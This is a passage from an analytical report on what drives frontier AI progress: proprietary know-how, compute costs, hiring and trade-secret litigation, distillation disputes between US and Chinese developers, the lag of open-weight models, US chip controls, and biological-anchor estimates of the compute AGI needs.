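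Data takes up far more space. Buck and Anders note that companies that release a model's weights often still keep secret its data mix, the proportions of code, web pages, books and other text. The secrecy makes sense if Patel and Han are right that better data has saved more compute than better recipes, at least at small scale. For reinforcement learning, a developer also needs tasks and the software to run and grade them. A thief could copy a whole collection of tasks, but a model learns little from tasks once it solves nearly all of them, so the thief would soon need people who can make harder ones.

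xAI has paid for this kind of know-how. In April 2026 it gave Cursor, which makes an AI coding editor, time on Colossus in return for data and intellectual property, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Two months later SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares. A coding editor can record which of a model's suggestions programmers keep, and those records make good training examples. The price also bought staff and a product with paying customers, so it doesn't show what the data alone was worth. Still, it is more than the estimated $47 billion cost of Colossus 2.

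Engineering know-how keeps the chips busy. Suppose that each chip, with its cables and power supply, fails once in five years on average. In a cluster of 100,000, something then fails every 26 minutes. One failure can stop the whole training job, which then restarts from its last backup. Saving too rarely loses work, and saving too often wastes time. If training pauses during each save, the best possible schedule still loses this share of the time:

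share lost ≈ √(2 × time to save ÷ time between failures)

With a 30-second save, the loss is about 20%, not counting the restarts. Cutting the save to 5 seconds reduces the loss to 8% and shortens the run by about 13%, which is worth nearly $40 million on the $300 million, 100,000-chip run priced earlier.

Suppliers sell some of this knowledge. Measured AI reports that xAI built the network at Colossus 1 from Nvidia's Ethernet equipment, and that Nvidia's standard design covers up to 100,000 GPUs. Larger clusters need a custom design, so the company's own engineers matter more there. Another company could copy their software, but it is adapted to their own company's hardware, and the copy would not include the engineers' experience of diagnosing unfamiliar faults.

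Judgement about which experiments to run is the hardest know-how to steal. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that testing an idea at scale often takes much more compute than inventing it. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute for work other than final training runs. Staff who avoided a quarter of that spending would have saved about $1.1 billion, more than twice the cost of the final runs.

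Some of this judgement is knowledge of past results, including negative ones, that could be shared in an email. Buck and Anders think OpenAI staff learned well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains. A competitor who knew that could have skipped some expensive runs. But researchers can't tell from a list of old results which new idea deserves a thousand chips next week. They learn to make that choice by running experiments and seeing which ones fail, so a company that wants the skill has to hire researchers who have it or train its own.

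### Pricing a better method

If a method reaches the same result with 1/m of the compute, its value to the developer is:

saving = compute bill × (1 − 1 ÷ m)

A method that needs a third of the compute is therefore worth two-thirds of what the run would otherwise cost. The table applies the formula to the $300 million example and to a $2 billion run, which is the middle of the range estimated earlier for the largest run of 2026.

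| Efficiency gain (m) | Saving on a $300 million run | Saving on a $2 billion run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | $14 million | $95 million |
| 1.5 | $100 million | $670 million |
| 3 | $200 million | $1.3 billion |
| 10 | $270 million | $1.8 billion |

Amodei's secret would be worth $100 million on the larger run if it improved efficiency by only about 5%, which a few lines of code could plausibly do. The same code would save a university with a $1 million budget less than $50,000, so know-how is worth most to companies that already have a lot of capital.

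A leading developer would usually spend the saving on a better model. A competitor without the method then has to pay m times as much to match that model. If the method gives a threefold gain and the developer spends $2 billion on the run, the competitor has to pay an extra $4 billion, three times what the developer could have saved.

The advantage lasts only until others find something as good. If everyone else's methods improve threefold a year, a threefold lead disappears in a year. At tenfold a year, the high estimate used earlier, the lead lasts less than six months.

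### How far private methods are ahead

There are few published estimates of this lead. Buck and Anders guess that joining a frontier company would teach a well-connected outside researcher about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. If methods improve by a factor of 3 to 10 a year, 2.5 months of progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6, which saves roughly 20% to 40% of the compute bill. This conversion is loose, because they were judging the information's usefulness for safety work, and they think secrets about algorithms matter least for that. They also note that an employee learns mostly one company's secrets, and not all of those.

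Some leads have been longer. OpenAI was working on its reasoning method by November 2023 and released o1, the first model to use it, ten months later. At the same rates of progress, a ten-month lead amounts to a factor of 2.5 to 7. The 2.5-month average may therefore combine long stretches with little advantage and a few breakthroughs with a large one. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* describes a similar cycle, in which a leading company jumps ahead at the start of each new era and the others then work out what it did.

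Mertens and colleagues tried to measure the advantage statistically by comparing models of the same size and period and calculating how much more each developer got out of its compute than small developers did. The table converts their coefficients into efficiency factors. The ranges exclude uncertainty about the effect of compute itself.

| Developer | Efficiency compared with small developers | 95% range |
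|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 61 | 37 to 99 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
| Meta | 5 | 1 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |

The ranges for xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic are too wide to rank the companies. Microsoft's figure is much more certain, but it mostly describes small models. The study also counts learning from a stronger "teacher" model as part of a company's efficiency, so a high factor may partly reflect compute that someone else paid for. The data leave out reasoning models.

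Efficiency also varies among models from the same developer. After adjusting for size and date, a model near the top of the distribution used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom. Developers built some of these models for special purposes that the test did not measure. But the spread also suggests that a company with good methods doesn't apply them reliably, or doesn't know in advance which ones will work.

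Compute also helps produce know-how, so it is hard to separate the value of the two. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) observes that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had the chips to test many ideas. It concludes that a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the difference through efficiency. A shortage of chips pushes researchers to look for savings, and DeepSeek found several, but the leaders can adopt whatever DeepSeek publishes.

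### Anthropic, Meta and xAI compared

If capital were enough, companies with similar numbers of chips should build similar models. Anthropic, Meta and xAI provide a rough test. Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. In October 2026 it replaced much of the index with harder tests, most of them private, so scores from before and after are not comparable. The compute figures are Epoch AI's median estimates.

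| | AI compute, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Best score, old index | Best score found, new index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 63 (12 August 2026) | 58 (27 October 2026) |
| Meta | 1.0 | 62 (2 September 2026) | 44 (9 November 2026) |
| xAI | 0.6 | 61 (12 August 2026) | 50 at most (27 October 2026) |

The August scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026), and Meta's September score comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the new index, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google came next with 50, so any Grok model on the list scored 50 or lower.

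xAI owned the largest single site but had only half of Anthropic's total computing power, so its lower ranking could reflect a shortage of chips as much as a shortage of know-how.

xAI's early progress was remarkably fast. Musk founded it in March 2023 with eleven researchers, several of them from leading AI companies. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Grok 4 was only about a month behind the trend set by the best models when it came out in July 2025. That was 28 months after the company started, which is good evidence that a rich newcomer can hire enough know-how to get close to the frontier. But xAI also used a record amount of compute to get there, and Epoch AI thinks that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

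xAI then fell back. In March 2026 Musk wrote that it was "not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. By the end of that month all eleven of his co-founders had left. Grok 4.3, released in April, scored 38 on the old index. Grok 4.5 reached 56 in early July, and Grok 4.6 reached 61 in August, behind only Anthropic's models and level with OpenAI's best.

xAI gained 23 points in the months after its founders left, which suggests that its know-how was not mainly in their heads. Perhaps the remaining staff and the company's code held most of it. But in the same period xAI also received money from SpaceX, doubled the size of Colossus 2 between April and June, and gained data and people from Cursor. Musk also testified that xAI had partly trained Grok on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The recovery shows that a company can repair a weak position quickly,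 but not which of these factors was responsible.

Meta is a better test, because it had almost as much compute as Anthropic and was not short of money. Its best model was five months behind the trend in July 2024 and more than nineteen months behind in February 2026. About ten of those nineteen months had passed since Meta released Llama 4, its previous flagship, in April 2025, but Llama 4 was already about nine months behind when it was released.

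Meta responded with a hiring spree and a new research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The group released its first model in April 2026 (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*), and within five months a successor ranked third on the old index. This again suggests that a company with enough money can catch up by hiring people who have the know-how.

The recovery looks less complete on the harder tests. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives Muse Wonder, a larger Meta model, a score of 44, two points below Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot, a much smaller Chinese company. Muse Wonder cost $6.95 per task to run, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task. Prices include profit margins or discounts, so they measure efficiency imperfectly, but a gap this large probably reflects better methods at OpenAI. Developers can also tune their models to public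 tests, which may have made followers look closer to the leaders on the old index.

Anthropic had about 30% less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, and most of it belonged to other companies. If both companies devoted the same share of their chips to development, Anthropic's methods would have to be about 1.4 times as efficient for its models to match OpenAI's. Fortune reports that Anthropic says it trains and runs models more efficiently than its rivals, but any company raising money has an incentive to say so. Ordinary progress in methods would close a 1.4-fold gap in only a few months, so the leading companies may differ much less in know-how from each other than from everyone else.

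Management and product strategy could explain some of the differences without any secret methods. Musk himself blamed the way xAI was built rather than a missing technique. Grok also had only about 117 million monthly users in March 2026, compared with roughly a billion for ChatGPT, by Measured AI's figures. Having fewer users means less revenue and fewer examples of what people want from a model. Anthropic has concentrated on coding, which makes up a quarter of the new index. With only three companies to compare, all of which changed staff, strategy and hardware at once, nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

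The cases show that chips alone are not enough. They also suggest that a newcomer can acquire the know-how, at least if it can pay frontier salaries.

### What companies pay for know-how, and how they protect it

Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Star researchers can earn far more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though he was talking about a competitor and probably few people received such an offer.

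Even that sum can make commercial sense. A developer that spends $20 billion a year on R&D compute would recover $100 million if one researcher made that compute half a percent more productive. However, the offers also pay for talent, future ideas and keeping a valuable person away from a competitor, so they don't show how much the secrets alone are worth.

Companies have had limited success using the courts to stop staff from taking knowledge with them when they leave. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for Grok, to their new jobs. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had pointed only to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, and not to any misconduct by OpenAI (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026).

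xAI tried again with an amended complaint about an engineer, Xuechen Li, who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed that version in June and barred any further attempt. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), she found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets or that he revealed any in the presentation. Asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, she reasoned in the ruling covered by Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

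Individuals who copy files face much greater risks. xAI sued Li separately, and in February 2026 the FBI was investigating whether he had stolen trade secrets. Anything he said in the civil case could help prosecutors, but silence could count against him there, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v. OpenAI lawsuit*. A federal judge in California upheld a former Google engineer's conviction for stealing trade secrets. The judge overturned his espionage convictions because the evidence did not prove that he had intentionally worked with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

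The law protects source code, data sets and documents reasonably well, but it gives very little protection to judgement, such as a researcher's skill at choosing experiments. A company can sue someone who downloads its training code. In California, it usually can't stop a former researcher from using that skill at a competitor, because the state voids most agreements that forbid employees to join one.

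Companies can protect their know-how by publishing less, which costs less than suing. In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3's size and the amount of text it trained on, and in 2022 DeepMind published the scaling law that its competitors had been keeping secret. An audit mentioned earlier found no estimates of training compute for the closed models of 2026. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* quotes Aschenbrenner's 2024 claim that the leading companies "have stopped publishing their advances". He overstated this, since some important methods still appear in papers, particularly from Chinese developers.

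Companies sometimes hold back whole models. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) points out that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that could perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and did not plan to release it for months. Outsiders who compare public models can therefore underestimate a company's lead.

Secrecy also makes the value of know-how harder to measure. Mertens and colleagues had to rely on one website's estimates of size and training data for many of the closed models they studied. Their main results held up when they removed those models, but doing so also removed much of the evidence about the companies whose secrets are probably worth the most.

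## How know-how spreads to competitors

OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The following January DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons in a similar way. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts R1 130 days behind the first closed model with an equal score. (A closed model is one whose parameters the developer keeps to itself.)

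A follower can catch up this fast without the leader's code by reading papers, downloading open-weight models, hiring people who know the methods, and training on the leader's model's answers.

### Papers, downloads and people

A paper can pass a training recipe to everyone at once. DeepSeek described R1's training publicly, so American developers could use its methods too. Even if a company publishes nothing, launching a product shows competitors that its approach works. After o1 came out, competitors could put chips into reinforcement learning with much less fear of wasting them.

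An open-weight release gives away the finished model but usually not the way to make it. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the training data and code, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2. Few well-known models qualify. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable releases and found that none came with its data recipe. Someone who downloads such a model can skip pre-training and adapt it, but still has to work out how to build a better one. American companies build on Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the US start-up Thinking Machines pre-trained its Inkling model independently, then used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin the next stage of training.

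People who change employers take with them judgement that papers and downloads leave out, and US courts have done little to stop them from moving. These moves probably help Meta and xAI more than they help Chinese companies because, according to Epoch AI, most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there.

### How distillation works

Distillation uses a strong model, the teacher, to train a weaker one, the student. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* separates two meanings of the word. In the technical sense, which dates from 2015, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token *w*. Training reduces this error:

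error = −Σ p_teacher(w) × ln p_student(w)

An outsider who pays for access to a closed model usually gets only its text, not all those probabilities. For each position in the text, the sum then shrinks to a single term:

error = −ln p_student(the token that the teacher wrote)

This is the formula for ordinary pre-training, except that a model wrote the text. The preferred term for the practice in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is therefore "training on synthetic data."

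The follower sends the teacher model questions or tasks in an area where it wants to improve, collects the answers and any visible reasoning, discards the bad ones and trains the student model on the rest. A Reuters investigation, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), describes a small example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.

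Larger collections now contain much longer answers. By the RLHF Book's figures, a well-known set from 2023 had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or roughly 190 tokens per prompt. A 2025 set for reasoning had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or 8,300 per prompt. Even that is cheap to train on. For a student with 32 billion parameters, one pass through the larger set takes:

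6 × 32 billion × 10 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is less than a thousandth of the compute DeepSeek used for V3. The figure excludes the compute used to pre-train the student model, which someone has already paid for.

DeepSeek measured how much carries over in its 2025 paper on R1, where the teacher was its own model. It trained smaller open-weight models on R1's answers. CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results, lists R1 at 97.3% on a set of competition maths problems. A student with 32 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion, scored 94.3%. (R1 activates only a fraction of its parameters for each token, so the difference in running cost is much smaller than those sizes suggest.)

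The student model scored nearly as high as R1 but made about twice as many mistakes, 5.7% instead of 2.7%. If errors were independent, the student would have a 50% chance of solving about 12 such problems in a row, compared with about 25 for R1. Maths is also a favourable case for the follower, who can use a program to check the answers and discard the wrong ones.

Distillation mainly supplies data. The teacher model's answers do not reveal its training software or the experiments that failed. The follower also still needs a good base model and chips to train it on. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

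### Measuring the lag

Raschka measures how far open-weight models are behind closed ones using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

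Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so a figure from release day makes the lag look shorter than it usually is.

Barry makes a similar comparison in Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index of cybersecurity ability. The best open-weight model on that index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Raschka's gap of three months is shorter partly because he could measure Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out after Epoch AI published Barry's comparison in October 2026.

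The measured lag also depends on what is tested. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on general ability since January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were about four months behind on narrow cybersecurity tasks and seven on long ones. Small differences in reliability add up over a long task, which may explain the larger gap.

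Public benchmarks, which developers can see in advance, probably make followers look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that uses 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

| What the test measures | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
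| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, summer 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Public benchmarks (LessWrong post) | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks (LessWrong post) | 8 to 10 months |

A single release can change the estimated gap between open and closed models a lot. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek-V3 9.8 months behind in December 2024, while Raschka puts R1, released the next month, a little over four months behind. Both count back to the first closed model with an equal score. They use different indexes, but most of the change must come from R1's ability to reason.

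Mozilla converts the lag into a difference in ability. It estimates from METR's data that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind on the length of task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

So when the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open-weight one can handle about 7 hours.

All these figures compare released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones, as OpenAI did with the mathematics model it held back in 2025. The lag behind the best existing model is therefore longer than these figures show, though nobody outside the companies knows how much longer.

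### The accusations and the replies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It objected to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms of service, but said that distillation is a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models.

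In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list. The agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the "critical core" of how the companies develop models. The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data acquired through distillation.

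China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless the next day. According to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, the ministry described distillation as a "neutral technical approach" that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Their newspaper, the state-run Global Times, also objected that the agencies had provided no evidence. Reuters reported that at talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft.

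Part of this dispute is about permission, and the two sides' statements are compatible because distillation can be a standard technique even if using fake accounts to do it breaks a contract. The relevant question for the cost of frontier AI is how much distillation contributed to Chinese models' progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

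The published numbers fit the second view somewhat better. Developers pre-train on trillions of tokens, so billions of tokens from American models would be a tiny part of the total. But 10 billion tokens is enough for a large reasoning data set, so they could still make up most of the examples used to teach a model to reason or write code. Distillation may therefore be central to the later stages of training but not to training as a whole.

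More copying has not reliably produced a better model. In *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, Anthropic counts at least 150,000 exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. MiniMax had almost four times as many as Moonshot, yet Moonshot makes the leading open-weight model. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic could count only the exchanges with its own models that it detected.

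The dates raise further doubts about how much the copying explains. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to Raschka, Fable 5 became available around 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 in July, so the data can have shaped only the last weeks of training. K3 was 95 days behind at its release, so it matched closed models from the spring rather than Fable 5. The agencies also list GPT-5 as a teacher model for V3 and R1, although it came out seven months after R1. They may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but they date the campaign to between late 2024 and mid-2025.

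Developers may also now depend less on American teacher models. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that strong open-weight models can now serve as teachers, which removes much of the need for closed ones. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes frontier models' outputs as a cheap way to get a model started on reasoning, but not as the main driver of Chinese progress.

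### What a cheap follower proves

A short lag is good evidence that secrets do not protect a lead for long. It is much weaker evidence that the frontier is cheap, because a follower benefits from work it did not pay for. If DeepSeek had bought 10 billion tokens from American models at $10 per million, it would have paid $100,000, which is little compared with its reported training cost of $5.6 million. Neither figure includes the large amount that American companies spent developing those models.

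A short wait explains only part of how a follower can match the leader for much less money. If the cost of a given capability falls 4.2-fold a year, the middle rate used earlier, waiting three months saves about 30% and waiting six months saves about half. A company that matches the leader after three months for a tenth of the money must have saved the rest in other ways, unless its figure covers only the final training run. It may have copied answers from the leader's model, avoided some of the leader's mistakes or found better methods of its own. Copying did not spare followers most of the experiments, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spent more than three-quarters of their R&D compute outside final runs.

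Chinese companies do more than copy, since they clearly lead in open-weight models, where Kimi is about three months ahead of Ergo. They have also found ways to make models cheaper, such as DeepSeek's design for saving memory on long inputs. Z.ai claims that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. Low prices have attracted users. Chen and Li cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, showing that Chinese models had more weekly use than American ones for 19 weeks in a row. These figures are weak evidence about the whole market, because large companies often buy directly from a developer.

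DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best evidence that a follower can rediscover a method. DeepSeek trained it from V3's base model by reinforcement learning, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. R1-Zero scored 95.9% on a maths test on which R1 scored 97.3%. American models may still have helped, since V3's training text may have contained their answers, but the result would be hard to explain if Chinese developers could only imitate another model's reasoning.

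DeepSeek found important savings and reproduced a new method within months, with an eighth or less of the compute of the leader, OpenAI. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips, many of them weaker versions. OpenAI had roughly 425,000 H100-equivalents in January 2025, if its capacity then quadrupled to 1.7 million by the end of the year.

The know-how that has spread to competitors has not been enough for them to reach the frontier first. Every open-weight release that Raschka lists came out after a closed model had reached the same score, and OpenAI and Google introduced the largest changes in method. Chinese developers' record so far is consistent with two explanations: they may have lacked the ideas, or they may have had them but lacked the chips to test them at scale.

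### Chip controls as a test

A change in US policy may help to separate them. Chinese companies have been able to use advanced Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for such rentals when they provide large amounts of computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

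Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas suppliers (Faisal 2026, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*). People familiar with the company told Reuters that it usually releases a major model every six months, and expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Its next major model, Kimi K4, might not arrive until mid-2027.

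A longer wait between releases would have a predictable effect on the lag. If each new model starts out two months behind, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, and the lag then grows until the next one:

average lag = lag at release + half the time between releases

With six months between releases: 2 + 3 = 5 months

With twelve months between releases: 2 + 6 = 8 months

Other companies' models could fill some of the gap, but a company with fewer chips would probably start more than two months behind. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

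Moonshot expects that losing its rented chips would double the time it takes to build a model. This supports the view that followers need a lot of compute as well as published methods and copied answers. The expectation is only a forecast from unnamed people, though, and the company has not yet lost access to the chips.

American developers have made distillation harder at the same time, which prevents a clean test. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing distillation permanently would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent companies such as these more than large technology groups with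 their own data.

If Chinese developers' lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the growth comes from having fewer chips and how much from having less access to leading models' answers. If the lag stays near four months and the restrictions have worked, those developers will have kept pace with less of both. That would count against the idea that staying close to the frontier takes either a leader to copy or an enormous supply of chips.

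## Could AGI be reached without a large cluster?

The leading American and Chinese developers all build much the same kind of system, a large neural network trained on huge amounts of text. A different kind of system might need far fewer chips. The main reason to think so is the human brain, which learns to do skilled intellectual work without a data centre.

### A lifetime of brain computation for $1.4 million

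Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. He consulted more than 30 experts. His preferred method estimated how many operations it would take to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to perform the same tasks, which gave 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He also looked at parts of the visual system that software can already imitate, and at a physical upper limit based on the brain's energy use.

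These estimates are loose. Carlsmith is a philosopher by training, neuroscientists have no agreed figure, and he suspects the people he interviewed tended to give low numbers. Still, his central figure is close to the speed of a single H100 at 16-bit precision.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, turned the estimate into a training budget. She reckoned that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from a baby to peak productivity:

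10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

If the chips reach 40% of their peak speed and rent for $2 an hour, that much computation costs:

10²⁴ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 694,000 GPU-hours

694,000 × $2 ≈ $1.4 million

About 320 H100s would complete the computation in three months. The cost would be $14,000 at the low end of Carlsmith's main range and $140 million at the high end. At 10²¹ FLOP per second, it would be $1.4 trillion.

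Carlsmith notes that a machine matching the brain would need enough memory, and fast access to it, as well as speed. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its cells. If each took one byte to store, storing them all would take 1,250 to 12,500 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. One H100 could therefore match the brain's speed and still have far too little memory for a model of that size. Renting more chips need not cost more in total, because they would finish the work sooner.

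Developers passed 10²⁴ FLOP years ago. DeepSeek-V3 used about three times as much, and Grok 4 about 500 times as much. If a lifetime of brain computation is enough for AGI, then developers already have enough compute but lack an algorithm that learns as well as the brain does. The $1.4 million is the price of using such an algorithm once someone has it, and Carlsmith warns that the right software "may be very hard to create".

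### What Cotra's other anchors assume

Cotra wanted to know how much compute it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a "transformative" model. She meant one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which is probably a higher bar than Competent AGI. The lifetime figure was one of six starting points, which she called biological anchors. Three others assume a neural network somewhat more powerful than the brain and use this formula:

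training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model uses to process as much material as a person takes in during one second, about 10¹⁶ FLOP. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴, and K × P^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs. H, the effective horizon, is how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether a change improved it. That might be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

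The medians and weights in the table come from Epoch AI's summary of her report. The last column is a rough conversion to today's prices. It assumes the same $1.4 million per 10²⁴ FLOP and that methods became three times as efficient each year for the six years since 2020.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median compute, 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight | Rough cost now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Learning somewhat less efficient than a child's | 10²⁸ | 5% | $19 million |
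| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% | $190 billion |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | $57 trillion |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% | $19,000 trillion |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% | $1.9 trillion |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | Over 10²⁰ dollars |

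The remaining 10% covers the chance that every anchor is too low. The costs are useful only for comparing the anchors. The short-horizon run would cost $8 trillion at the low rate of progress used earlier, 1.6-fold a year, and $140 million at the high rate, tenfold a year.

The lifetime anchor counts only what one person learns after birth. It takes the brain's learning algorithm as given, along with any head start that babies inherit, such as a feel for faces or for the structure of language. (Cotra's median is 10,000 times the raw figure of 10²⁴ partly to allow for this.) The evolution anchor also includes the cost of finding the algorithm. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time over 10¹⁶ seconds, and that each had the computing power of a tiny worm:

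10²¹ × 10⁴ FLOP per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Researchers would have to spend that much only if they searched as blindly as natural selection, starting from a network of a few dozen neurons. The genome anchor assumes that they can do much better and find a design as compact as our DNA, which is about 750 megabytes. They would still have to train it on tasks that take years to give feedback. Cotra doubted that anyone could quickly find such a compact design, because today's networks use each parameter far less intensively.

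She also gave two main reasons for doubting the lifetime anchor. The first was that existing models learned much less efficiently than people, as GPT-3's training text amounted to about 100 human lifetimes of reading. The second was that if $30 million to $1 billion could buy a transformative model, some rich company would already have paid for one.

Cotra's argument about rich companies has weakened, because developers have since spent such sums and AI revenue has soared, but her argument about inefficient learning has held up. If methods became three times as efficient each year, Grok 4's 2025 training run was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, ten times her median for the lifetime anchor. Yet GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, fell far short of AGI on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure. Current methods evidently learn far less efficiently than a child, but this is weak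 evidence about methods nobody has invented yet.

### The case for a missing idea

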